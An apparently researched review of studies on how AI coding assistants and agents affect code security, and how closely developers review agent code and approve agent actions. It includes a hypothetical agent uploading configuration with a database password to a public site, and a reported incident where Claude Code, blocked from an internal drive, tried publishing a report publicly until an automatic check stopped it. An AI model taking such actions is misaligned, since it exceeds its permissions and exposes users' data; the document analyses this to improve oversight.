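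The line-completion tool harmed security less, largely because of when people used it. Most developers in that group began by searching the web and copied or retyped what they found, so the tool's suggestions either never appeared or came after they had decided what to write. One developer started with a secure encryption mode, ran into an unrelated error, and accepted the tool's suggestion of the weak mode while using it to fix the error.

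Twelve of the 30 developers worked mainly in cybersecurity, and they did no better with the tools than the others. Of the four security experts who had the block-writing tool, three accepted the SQL injection flaw and two accepted command injection, which lets an attacker run commands on the server. Most of the experts later said they already knew about these kinds of problems, though many were unfamiliar with safe encryption practice. They had concentrated on getting the programs to work in the time available. Two of the developers who rejected suggestions did so for reasons other than a suspected vulnerability. One wrote her own code for the command task because starting with the tool would have made its answer seem like the only one. Another rejected code because he doubted it would work, and said he would happily have used it otherwise.

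The group without AI often wrote secure code by accident. Eight of the ten avoided command injection because they left a Python setting at its safe default without thinking about it. On the encryption task, several found the same web page with a sound example. Although this group wrote safer code than the groups with AI tools, this doesn't show that they checked it more carefully.

### Why the studies disagree

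The studies disagree partly because developers working without AI performed so differently in each. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, 90% of unassisted developers wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 21% in Jost and colleagues' study. An assistant that introduced the flaw in half of all programs would therefore appear to improve security in the first study and reduce it in the second.

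The choice of task also affects the results. Perry and colleagues found no clear harm on their one C task, and the other two early studies that found none, by Sandoval and colleagues and Asare and colleagues, used only C. On Perry and colleagues' C task, Codex kept answering in JavaScript or Go, and no participants copied its output directly, so it could do little harm or good. On their database task, Codex readily wrote code that pasted the user's text into a command, which is how SQL injection arises, and participants copied its output more often than on any other task.

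Mousavi and colleagues and Jost and colleagues explicitly asked participants for security, while Bappy and colleagues deliberately left it out of their task descriptions. Asking may well help, but it was not enough, since every program in the Copilot study still had flaws and the average program in the Gemini study avoided about two out of five. People who are asked for security pay attention to it, but they still have to work out which check is missing.

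Studies also score security differently. Classing programs only as fully secure or not treats one minor weakness the same as six serious ones. Counting bugs per line separates the two cases but rewards long-winded code. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, argue that such inconsistencies often cause the conflicting findings about AI and human code. They recommend giving people and models identical instructions and confirming that code works before assessing its security. Mousavi and colleagues and Jost and colleagues excluded programs that didn't work. Perry and colleagues included some, so part of the difference in security they found may reflect people who struggled with the task as a whole.

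Together, the experiments don't support a general rule that developers write less secure code with AI than without it. Perry and colleagues found probable harm with Codex, and Oh and colleagues found a lot of harm when the suggestions were deliberately bad. The studies with newer models found no significant difference or a slight benefit. Most samples were too small to detect modest effects in either direction.

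### Whether developers notice

The evidence that developers fail to notice insecure code is more consistent than the evidence that AI makes code less secure. Developers can misjudge how secure their code is even when AI has not made it less secure.

Mousavi and colleagues asked 44 developers after each task whether they had solved it securely. None of the programs was fully secure. Based on the published percentages, the developers agreed that their solution was secure in 62 of 88 answers, were neutral in 15 and disagreed in 11. Some of those who agreed may have meant that the program was reasonably safe, not flawless, but most had missed basic protections even though they knew the study was about security.

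Jost and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Developers rated the security of their programs at 5.2 to 5.5 out of 7 on average, but those programs earned about two of the five available points. Developers were more confident that their code worked, with averages between 6.3 and 6.8, so they made some allowance for security being less certain, but not nearly enough.

It is less clear whether AI makes this overconfidence worse. In Perry and colleagues' study, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure on every task, although their answers were usually less secure. On the encryption task, people who wrote insecure answers rated them 3.5 for security on average if they had the assistant and 2.0 if they did not. In the Copilot study, developers recognised that their code was insecure in three of 44 cases with Copilot and eight of 44 without, but the difference was not statistically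 significant. In the Gemini study, developers rated their code's security slightly higher with AI (5.4 and 5.5, against 5.2), but the actual scores were also higher. Overconfidence is common among developers without AI, and an assistant may add a little to it.

Perry and colleagues are also the only researchers here who directly compared trust with the security of the resulting code. People who wrote secure answers trusted the assistant less than people who wrote insecure ones. On the folder task, for instance, their average trust ratings were 1.5 and 4.0. But only four people with the assistant wrote a secure answer to that task, and only one did on the signing task, where the gap was also large. Participants also gave their ratings after finishing, so anyone who had spotted and repaired a bad suggestion would naturally have come to trust the assistant less. The finding therefore fits the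 idea that scrutiny reduces trust just as well as the idea that trust reduces scrutiny.

How much people changed the assistant's suggestions is a better clue to what they were doing. Among participants who had the assistant, 87% of secure answers differed substantially from anything it had suggested. Security experience made a difference on some tasks. On the database task, participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 7% for those with it. On the signing task, the two groups copied about equally often (15% and 17%).

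### What depends on old models

Perry and colleagues and Sandoval and colleagues measured rates of insecure code with Codex models that developers no longer use, and Asare and colleagues tested a version of Copilot from the same period, so these figures don't show the risk of using a current assistant. Sandoval and colleagues' finding that people wrote most of the bugs is also out of date because the students in their study wrote 60% of the code themselves, while many developers now leave nearly all the writing to agents. The Copilot in Mousavi and colleagues' study ran GPT-4o, and Santos de Moura and colleagues found that OpenAI's newer models write working but insecure code much less often on small tasks. A current model might also do better on the follow-up prompt.

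The acceptance rates that Oh and colleagues reported depend less on the age of the model, because the researchers controlled the quality of the suggestions. The rates do depend on the type of tool, which, unlike an agent, produced short pieces of code that a person could read in a minute.

Developers have failed to ask for security, or to notice that it is missing, with models from Codex to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Perry and colleagues' study, 1% of prompts mentioned security, and several years later at least 12 of the 14 developers whom Bappy and colleagues watched left it out of their first prompt. Better models will make some of these omissions harmless. If an assistant always checks the name on a server's certificate, for example, the developer doesn't have to remember to ask. But the tool may have no way to get a rule about who is allowed to edit which profile unless someone writes it down.

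## How closely developers review code and approve agents' actions

A developer who uses a coding agent has to check both the code it writes and the actions it takes along the way. Suppose an online shop's password-reset emails have stopped arriving, and a developer asks an agent to find out why. The agent requests permission to run a command that uploads the mail system's log and settings to a public file-sharing site, so that it can link to them in a bug report. The developer approves the command. The agent then finds a misspelled server address and corrects it. A colleague reads the one-line diff carefully, sees that it is right, and merges it. But the uploaded settings also contained the password to the customer database, which is now public, and the diff shows only the corrected address.

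Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident in which Claude Code failed to upload a report to one of the company's internal drives and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check blocked the command.

Reviewing code and approving an agent's actions require different judgements. A reviewer can reread a finished change and reject it before it does any harm. A developer approving an action has to predict what a command will do, usually in the middle of other work, and a bad command can do damage before anyone looks at the diff.

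### What agent users say they check

Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 agent users in August and September 2026 about both reviewing code and approving agents' actions. Of the respondents, 79% used Claude Code, 59% used GitHub Copilot's agent mode and about half used OpenAI's Codex. Half used agents every day, and about half worked on proprietary or confidential code.

When reviewing an agent's code, 63% compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected diffs and 53% tried to understand the approach behind the changes. Fewer relied on automated tests (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%). Comparing code with the requirements, the most common check, misses the profile endpoint's flaw if the requirements don't specify who may edit a profile.

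Most respondents said they adapted their reviews to AI-written code. When a pull request contained a lot of it, 57% paid more attention to whether the change was unnecessarily large or complex, and only 7% reviewed it about the same way as any other. Many had trouble with large changes (55%) and with spotting problems in plausible-looking code (51%). Most (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

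To control agents, 63% required an approval or warning before risky actions, and 53% restricted what agents could access. Only 20% logged or audited agents' actions. Without a log, the team at the online shop might have no way to learn that the agent had uploaded the settings.

### Careful reviewers and careless approvals

Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked how often people approved seven kinds of action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one kind. The share was highest for using the internet, external services or connected tools (36%) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%). The 21% is more worrying than the 64%, which would include a developer who often approves web searches without close review but carefully checks every command that touches a password.

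People who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving agents' actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other 97. The odds of doing this (the number who did divided by the number who didn't) were 64 to 41 for careful reviewers and 65 to 32 for the rest. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an *odds ratio* of 0.77, where 1 would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 1.42, so careful reviewers as a group could be considerably more careful about actions than other people, or slightly less.

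People who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review: reading secrets, accessing personal or confidential data, changing the configuration of live systems, and running destructive or privileged commands. The differences were moderate. In random pairs of one person who inspected diffs and one who didn't, the inspector was the more careful of the two more often than the other person was, by 25 to 33 percentage points. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before approving, although it would not have shown the upload at the shop. Another possible explanation is that cautious people read both diffs and prompts. The other review habits had little connection with approvals, though people who consulted documentation were more likely to let agents read secrets without close review.

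Developers who gave agents more autonomy also did not compensate by watching their actions more closely. Greater autonomy went with more approvals without close review in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action that the researchers tested, and it did not go with more safeguards in any. Autonomy depended far more on the developer than on the work. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in autonomy and differences between activities for only 2%, even though the activities ranged from writing documentation to security and compliance.

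Surprisingly, respondents who knew of risks were less careful about approving agents' actions. Nearly three quarters of respondents knew of at least one security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents. Of those, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 people who reported no incidents or concerns. The odds of doing so were about three times as high in the first group (odds ratio 3.02), though the share was only about 1.6 times as high. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly, so the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and for how they were recruited. The odds ratio fell only to 2.76, but its confidence interval ran from 1.32 to 5.78, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

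The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems approved six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than the others did. Most respondents were concerned about risk, with 68% very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets and 62% about unsafe commands. Those who were more concerned took some extra privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details from prompts, but they didn't use more safeguards on agents.

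All of these are self-reports collected at a single point in time, so they can't establish cause and effect. Some people may have learned of an incident only after forming their approval habits. It can also be sensible to approve a familiar, harmless command without studying it, and the survey did not cover which commands people had approved in advance through their settings. Two developers could both say that they "often" approve commands without close review, even if one sees only rare, risky requests and the other sees fifty a day to run tests.

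### A larger workload for reviewers

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe about code review across whole teams. Of the 377 who responded, 325 completed the survey. Kerner (2026) describes it in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, a VentureBeat article. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code review tool, sponsored LeadDev's report and benefits if companies conclude that human reviewers can't cope alone.

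Half the respondents said that the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since the adoption of AI tools, and 67% said that pull requests had become larger. Review capacity was now the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, according to 45% of respondents. While 38% said that reviews had become slower, 25% said that they had become faster.

Even so, 82% said that developers manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. By comparison, 52% of Wu, Wermke and colleagues' respondents *carefully* reviewed most or all of it. Other answers in the LeadDev survey help explain the difference. Asked how well they understood such code, 58% said they understood its intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written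 ones.

Reviewers could cope with the volume by reading risky changes closely and skimming the rest, but 68% of respondents said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed deeper scrutiny. Only 14% said their organisations had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently.

Forty-seven percent of respondents said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that the same agents had written, and 74% said a human always or usually verified what an AI review tool flagged. This verification helps catch false alarms, but not vulnerabilities that the tool fails to flag. An agent that left out the ownership check when it wrote the endpoint may well miss the omission when it reviews the code.

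Responsibility is also unclear when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. In the survey, 48% held the person who requested such a change accountable for how it behaved in production, while 14% chose the person who approved it. Only 22% said their organisations tracked defects that reached production, so most would have trouble telling whether hurried reviews were letting more through.

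### What GitHub's records show

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in popular open-source projects, and 61% had no recorded review. Unlike self-reports, repository records don't depend on developers' memory or their wish to look careful.

That figure reflects the projects more than the agents. When Duma and colleagues compared agents' pull requests with people's in the same projects, the agents' were slightly more likely to receive a review. The table shows their counts converted to shares of all pull requests in those projects.

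| Who reviewed it | Written by an agent | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 29% | 35% |
| AI tools only | 41% | 35% |
| People only | 6% | 17% |
| People and AI tools | 24% | 14% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of those by people. About a quarter of people's comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a test, compared with less than 2% on human-written ones. The remaining comments include real criticism but also remarks like "thanks", so even counting these is a poor way to measure how closely people checked the code.

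A missing review doesn't prove that nobody checked the code, because a developer working alone may read the agent's diff in her editor and merge it without commenting on GitHub. Comparisons also depend on who counts as an independent reviewer. In the GitHub data from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. For security, treating her as the author makes more sense, because a developer who forgot to tell the agent who may edit a profile, for example, is likely to forget it again when she reads the result.

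In the projects that Agarwal and colleagues followed, the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the usual level for human-written ones. That fits reasonably well with the LeadDev survey, in which 82% said that developers reviewed most or all AI code, although the survey collected people's opinions of their own organisations rather than counting pull requests in open-source projects.

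Individual reviewers may become less careful with agent-written code over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests during about seven months of 2025. Between each person's earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of people's reviews to the last. Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects did not rise, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

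Yu and colleagues think reviewers most likely got used to agents' code and inspected it less. They had no direct measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that the agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals. They treat the drop in comments as a sign of reduced effort, but a reviewer who finds less to object to will also write less. The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, though most of that may be waiting time. A follow-up analysis, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), again found rising approvals. Its authors had predicted that reviewers approving by reflex would use lower-effort wording in their comments, but they did not find this. The records therefore show that people approved more agent code as they gained experience, but not that they had stopped reading it.

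These results are compatible with the improvement that Agarwal and colleagues report. More agent-written changes may now get a human review while the average review becomes less demanding. The two analyses also cover mostly different months.

Studies disagree about whether agent-written code gets more discussion. Agarwal and colleagues found that it got less discussion and was merged much faster. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster merging but more comments, though the differences were negligible overall. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. Automatic comments may explain part of the disagreement, since they can make a discussion look more active than it was. In the shared projects that Duma and colleagues examined,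 AI tools wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests.

Private companies may differ from open-source projects, where a developer can often merge her own agent's work. Chen and Stratton found longer reviews with more comments in the firms they tracked. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, has data on 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. According to Nijat, in *PR Review Time Is Up 441%*, the median time in review rose 441%, and 31% more pull requests were merged without review. Both figures come from a vendor and are reported here second-hand. Developers in the same data also merged considerably more pull requests in total, according to Osmani in *Agentic Code Review*, so the unreviewed share may not have changed much.

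### Watching people read code

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used eye-tracking to observe how 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations read four short Python files during review. People had written all the code before AI assistants became common, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. They labelled different passages for different participants, so that the same lines appeared both with and without the label.

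Participants looked longer at code with the label. They spent roughly five seconds more on a six-line passage that normally took about 15 seconds, and 15 seconds (60%) more on a more complex passage of 25 lines. The label made little difference on very simple code.

Many participants said they had reviewed AI-labelled code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues tested this by measuring how far participants' eyes jumped between points, because short jumps usually mean line-by-line reading and long ones mean skimming. The label didn't change the length of the jumps, so the researchers conclude that reviewers spent more time on the code but were no more thorough. That conclusion is slightly harsh, because someone who reads a passage twice makes jumps of the same length both times, and most people would call a second reading more thorough. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did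 not count how many the participants found, so it isn't known whether the extra seconds helped.

Other participants underestimated the label's effect. Twenty of the 32 said they had treated labelled and unlabelled code alike, yet they still tended to give the marked passages or their prompts some extra attention. *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with 37 students reviewing patches unrelated to AI. The students put more visual effort into patches marked as high priority and rated them as better, but didn't report that the label had influenced their decisions.

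The AI label in Khojah and colleagues' experiment included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their reviews. Some went back and forth between the two to confirm that the code matched the prompt. Most of Wu, Wermke and colleagues' respondents favoured the same check, which can miss security flaws when the prompt doesn't mention security.

By contrast, an older experiment, *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022), found that programmers directed less visual attention to code from an early version of Copilot than to code they had written with a human partner. The results may differ because those programmers were in the middle of writing a program, whereas Khojah and colleagues' participants had sat down to review one. But AI users can also spend a lot of their programming time checking. For *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and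 colleagues (2026) had 76 people, mostly students, label recordings of their own screens, and those with AI focused more on evaluating and verifying results. The comparison group seldom or never used AI, so the two groups may have worked differently anyway.

### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Records of developers approving agents' actions come mainly from the companies that make the agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approved 97% of its requests for permission. But they rejected 39% of its plans, so they weren't approving everything automatically.

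Developers who read every request closely might still approve about 97% of them, because most are for routine steps such as running tests. The approval rate therefore doesn't prove carelessness, for the same reason that an acceptance rate doesn't measure calibrated trust. To find out whether developers are reading the requests, researchers need to include one that should be refused.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous permission requests by giving 1,053 paid testers a coding task in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

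The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, because they were using someone else's environment and had nothing of their own to lose. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly because people who click quickly get through more requests, and so may be overrepresented among those who saw the dangerous one late. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automatic check, which became the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. Even allowing for these limitations, most testers don't seem to have reviewed the requests carefully, since more than eight in ten approved a plainly dangerous command.

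Here the records and the self-reports agree. Most of Wu, Wermke and colleagues' respondents said they often approved some actions without close review, and most people did so when Anthropic tested them. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, write for Cursor, a competing coding-tool company, that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests, although Cursor, like Anthropic, is promoting an automatic alternative.

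Many developers had arranged not to see permission requests. In Anthropic's records, a quarter of interactive sessions began with them switched off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run certain commands without approval, and many of those rules allowed almost any command. A survey question about approving actions "without close review" can miss this group, because developers who have switched the requests off may truthfully say they rarely approve one that way.

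Experienced users give agents more control. The Decoder reports on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step. In line with this, 57% of respondents in the survey said they watched an agent's output and stepped in when necessary. But they stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%), and only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Watching also works better for mistakes that can be undone. A developer who sees the agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and reverse the change, but by the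 time she notices that it has uploaded the shop's settings, the database password is already public.

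## Why knowing the risk does not reliably lead to closer checking

An obvious way to make AI-written code safer is to tell developers how dangerous it can be. The argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers who know that AI-written code and agents' actions can cause security problems will check them more closely.
2. Closer checking finds the flaws.
3. Raising developers' awareness of the risk therefore makes the code safer.

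Knowing the risks of AI coding tools sometimes leads developers to check code more closely, but not dependably. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, agent users who knew of incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. At least 12 of the 14 developers whom Bappy and colleagues watched left security out of their first prompt, minutes after discussing it. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, three of the four security experts who used the tool that writes blocks of code accepted code open to SQL injection. Some results point the other way. Participants with security experience in Perry and colleagues' study copied less of the assistant's database code, and reviewers in Khojah and colleagues' study looked longer at passages with an AI label.

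The second premise depends on what the checker can see. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) reports that OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance, calls secure code review "probably the single-most effective technique" for finding security bugs early. Individual reviewers do less well than that suggests. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues had 146 people, most of them developers, review a Java change for managing employees' holidays. One version put an employee ID straight into a database command, the textbook pattern for SQL injection. The other accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number.

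After the review, the researchers told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, but not what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Many then found it, but 60 of the 146 never did. People were much better at finding the textbook pattern than the unchecked number. The shop's profile endpoint is more like the unchecked number, because nothing in its code looks like an attack.

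Even if both premises hold, the gain may be small. Suppose an awareness campaign raises the share of developers who look for security flaws from 30% to 45%, and those who look find half the flaws. In this invented example, the share of flaws caught would rise from 15% to 22.5%. Awareness could also help without extra checking if it led people to mention security in their prompts or restrict what agents can do. But in the survey of agent users, the respondents who worried most didn't use more safeguards.

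There are several explanations for the weakness of the first premise, and more than one may be right.

### Security is rarely the task

Researchers call security a *secondary goal*, something people want but did not set out to do. A developer who asks for an account page mainly wants the page to work. If it fails to save a new email address, she finds out within seconds, but a missing ownership check causes no trouble until someone attacks. She can therefore have working code without noticing that it is insecure.

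The best evidence that developers can know about a risk without checking for it comes from an experiment that varied reviewers' instructions. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people, nearly two thirds of whom reviewed code daily, a code change with two vulnerabilities: an error message that revealed sensitive information and a weak cryptographic algorithm. Reviewers asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect vulnerabilities as those who received no special instruction. The instruction defined a vulnerability but didn't teach reviewers how to find one. Many reviewers who didn't receive it therefore probably had the necessary knowledge but weren't using it.

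The instruction may also have worked as a hint. Someone who hears that the researchers are interested in security will suspect there is something to find, while a developer at work opens many changes that contain nothing dangerous. Making security an explicit goal is also not enough. The 60 reviewers in Braz and colleagues' study missed the flaw even after a direct warning, and none of the 88 programs in Mousavi and colleagues' study was fully secure, although the developers knew that security counted.

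AI tools may push security further into the background. Bappy and colleagues argue that the problem lies mainly in how the work is structured, rather than in ignorance or carelessness. The tool produces the feature a developer asks for, so the developer thinks about security, if at all, while reviewing the code instead of writing it, and must do so while trying to meet a deadline. This is plausible for the profile endpoint. Someone writing it by hand has to decide which record to update and may then wonder who is allowed to update it. But the researchers did not watch anyone work without AI, so they could not observe the shift itself. Developers also forget security when they write code by hand, as nine of the ten without AI did on Oh and colleagues' database task.

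### Watching a tool that is usually right

Psychologists usually define *automation complacency* as monitoring an automated system less often than one should, so that performance suffers (*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*). It affects experts as well as novices and is more likely when the system is highly reliable. In one experiment, people caught more of a machine's failures when it failed more often, though still fewer than when they did the job by hand.

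*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, concludes that complacency appears when people have other work to do at the same time. A developer who answers messages while an agent works in another window is in this situation. In the survey of agent users, people who found it more demanding to monitor agents during other tasks also agreed more strongly that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand. The correlation was weak (0.24), and Wu, Wermke and colleagues list as an open question whether the demands of supervision lead to such approvals or the other way round.

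Developers may check code less as tools become more reliable, because they find fewer faults when they do. If 20 of every 100 changes contain a fault that the developer can see, she finds one in every five changes she reads. If a better model reduces that to two, she finds one in every 50. Her experience also tells her mostly whether the code works, because vulnerabilities seldom become apparent. Bappy and colleagues found that developers trusted routine set-up code and security-critical code about equally, as one would expect if their trust came from seeing code run.

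But people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, possibly because they expect perfection and give too much weight to each error they notice. That fits the surveys in which most developers say they don't fully trust AI code. Even so, to save effort for other tasks, people also rely on aids they know are flawed, so a developer who checks too little doesn't necessarily overestimate the tool.

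The research on automation also applies better to watching an agent than to reviewing code. A person supervising a machine mostly waits for something to go wrong, and their attention drifts. Reviewing a diff is active work, and a reviewer who misses the ownership check may never have thought of it.

### Overrating one's eye for flaws

Developers may skip a slow check because they expect to notice anything serious in a quick one. For *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and asked whether the assertion was correct and how confident they were. An *assertion* is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't.

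The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases, so it did not indicate whether they were right. In one example, a function returned the values that two lists had in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion looked sensible but would have rejected the right answer whenever the first list contained a shared value twice. In think-aloud sessions with ten more people, many compared each part of the assertion with the function's description, which makes it easy to miss a case the description doesn't mention.

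Explanations in ordinary language did not help overall. Poor ones led to less accurate judgments than good ones, and they raised people's confidence from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25. Coding agents usually describe their changes in fluent prose, so a developer may become surer of a change without becoming better at judging it. Polished code may have a similar effect. Agarwal and colleagues collected public writing about code review by developers and companies, and found a common complaint that clean, conventional-looking AI code makes reviewers less wary. One source wrote that plausible violations are harder to catch than obvious ones.

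None of these tasks was about security, and the functions were short enough for an online survey. A rating of 4 out of 5 is not a probability, so it can't show exactly how overconfident anyone was. More importantly, Kaufman and Murali did not test whether the more confident programmers would have checked less. Developers in the Copilot and Gemini experiments overrated their finished programs, but that doesn't establish that overconfidence made them stop checking early. They may have checked as well as they could and then misjudged the result.

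If overconfidence does reduce checking, general warnings will do little to help, because a developer can accept that people miss flaws in AI code and still think that she catches them. Some of Klemmer and colleagues' interviewees seemed to think this way.

### Requests that people stop noticing

*Habituation* means that a person responds less to something the more often they encounter it. The clearest demonstration in security involves phone apps, not code. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a three-week experiment in which 102 students downloaded and ranked Android apps every weekday from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as charging their credit card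 or recording from the microphone at any time, and a quiz at the start confirmed that the students knew which four.

The students refused 87% of the dangerous apps at first but only 64% by the end, even though they knew the rule and had been warned that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps. They also cared about the risk. When the researchers asked them afterwards how much the four permissions concerned them, the average answer was 6.03 out of 7.

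The 64% includes a group for whom the researchers kept changing the warning's appearance. Among students who always saw the same design, which is closer to what a coding agent shows, compliance ended at 55%, according to Temple University's *Tuning out security warnings*. In the researchers' statistical model, each warning lowered these students' odds of refusing the next dangerous app by a little under 3%. Participants saw about 71 warnings over the three weeks, so the modeled reductions compounded to about 85%.

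The students might have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed the apps, which would be a reasonable change of belief rather than a loss of attention. A break can help distinguish the two, because attention recovers with rest but a belief that the apps are harmless should not fade overnight. Refusals did rise again after a day or more without warnings, although this result was only just statistically significant. In a separate experiment, Vance and colleagues showed people warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days. Responses in visual areas of the brain weakened with repetition and partly recovered between days, at least early in the week. The scanner sessions involved 260 warnings a day, far more than most people see, but the field experiment averaged fewer than five.

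A developer running a coding agent can easily get more than five requests in a morning. In Anthropic's test, refusals fell over the course of a session, which is consistent with habituation.

Reviewers may also become habituated to agents' pull requests, but this is less certain. Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals: justified trust, growing workload and habituation. They found that a reviewer's own experience with agents predicted approval, while the calendar date added almost nothing. This counts against the idea that the agents had merely improved, because better agents would get more approvals from new and experienced reviewers alike. But each reviewer's experience grows over time, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate.

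The findings of *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, the follow-up analysis of the same reviews, fit habituation less well. Changes in the approval rate came before changes in how technical the comments were, whereas if reviewers' attention had faded first, their comments should have become vaguer before their approvals rose. Diffs also differ from permission requests because each one is new. People can stop noticing a box that always looks the same, but they have to read at least some of a diff to know what they are approving.

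### More code than time to read it

A reviewer who knows that access checks can be missing may still not have time to look for this problem in every change. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer has two hours a day for six pull requests, or 20 minutes each. If agents raise the number to 15, each gets eight minutes. Tracing who may call the profile endpoint and finding the rule about who may edit what might take 15 minutes, so the reviewer could no longer do this for every pull request.

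Agarwal and colleagues describe two ways the volume of code could affect checking, based on a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads. Reviewers may read less deeply to keep up, or they may become too tired to care about doing the job properly. One developer wrote that a few hours of reading AI code was more draining than spending twice as long writing code. The researchers also suggest that shallow reviews leave people with a poorer understanding of the project, which makes later changes harder to judge. These claims come from practitioners' public writing, some of it meant to sell a product, and the researchers present them as hypotheses to test.

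The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers can keep up with the volume of code. Chen and Stratton's records from firms and the survey of agent users both suggest that they have trouble. But in Agarwal and colleagues' own data, the share of agents' merged pull requests that no human reviewed fell, even though the growing volume of code might have raised it. Among the reviewers Yu and colleagues followed, how long a pull request had waited was hardly related to whether it was approved. The link would probably be stronger if backlogs were driving approvals, although waiting time is a crude measure of how busy a reviewer is.

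The volume of code to check can't explain everything. Participants in both of Braz and colleagues' experiments had only one change to review, and many still missed the vulnerability. The developers in Bappy and colleagues' study had one task each.

### Who pays for a careful review

Developers also respond to what their employers reward. Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026), in *Software security is your highest priority. Do your developers know that?*, analysed answers from 962 people around the world who write code frequently. About 65% had a lot or a great deal of interest in developing secure software, while 22% said they had that much knowledge of it. Lack of interest was evidently not the main obstacle for most of them.

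Ryan and colleagues scored each workplace on twelve common security practices, such as testing whether an ordinary user can reach an administrator's functions. Developers at workplaces with more of these practices also tended to report having time, support and clear communication about security (a correlation of 0.63). Yet even where all twelve were in place, 59% of developers spent about two hours a week or less on security. The researchers point out that some of these teams may have built security into everything they do and no longer count it separately.

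Their question about breaches comes close to testing awareness directly, because few things make a risk more vivid than an attack on one's own code. More than half of those who had experienced a breach improved their practices for the long term. Even then, about a quarter of the individuals and teams didn't improve, and the rest dropped their changes within months. The survey closed in January 2022, before most developers used AI tools, and it relies on what people said about their workplaces.

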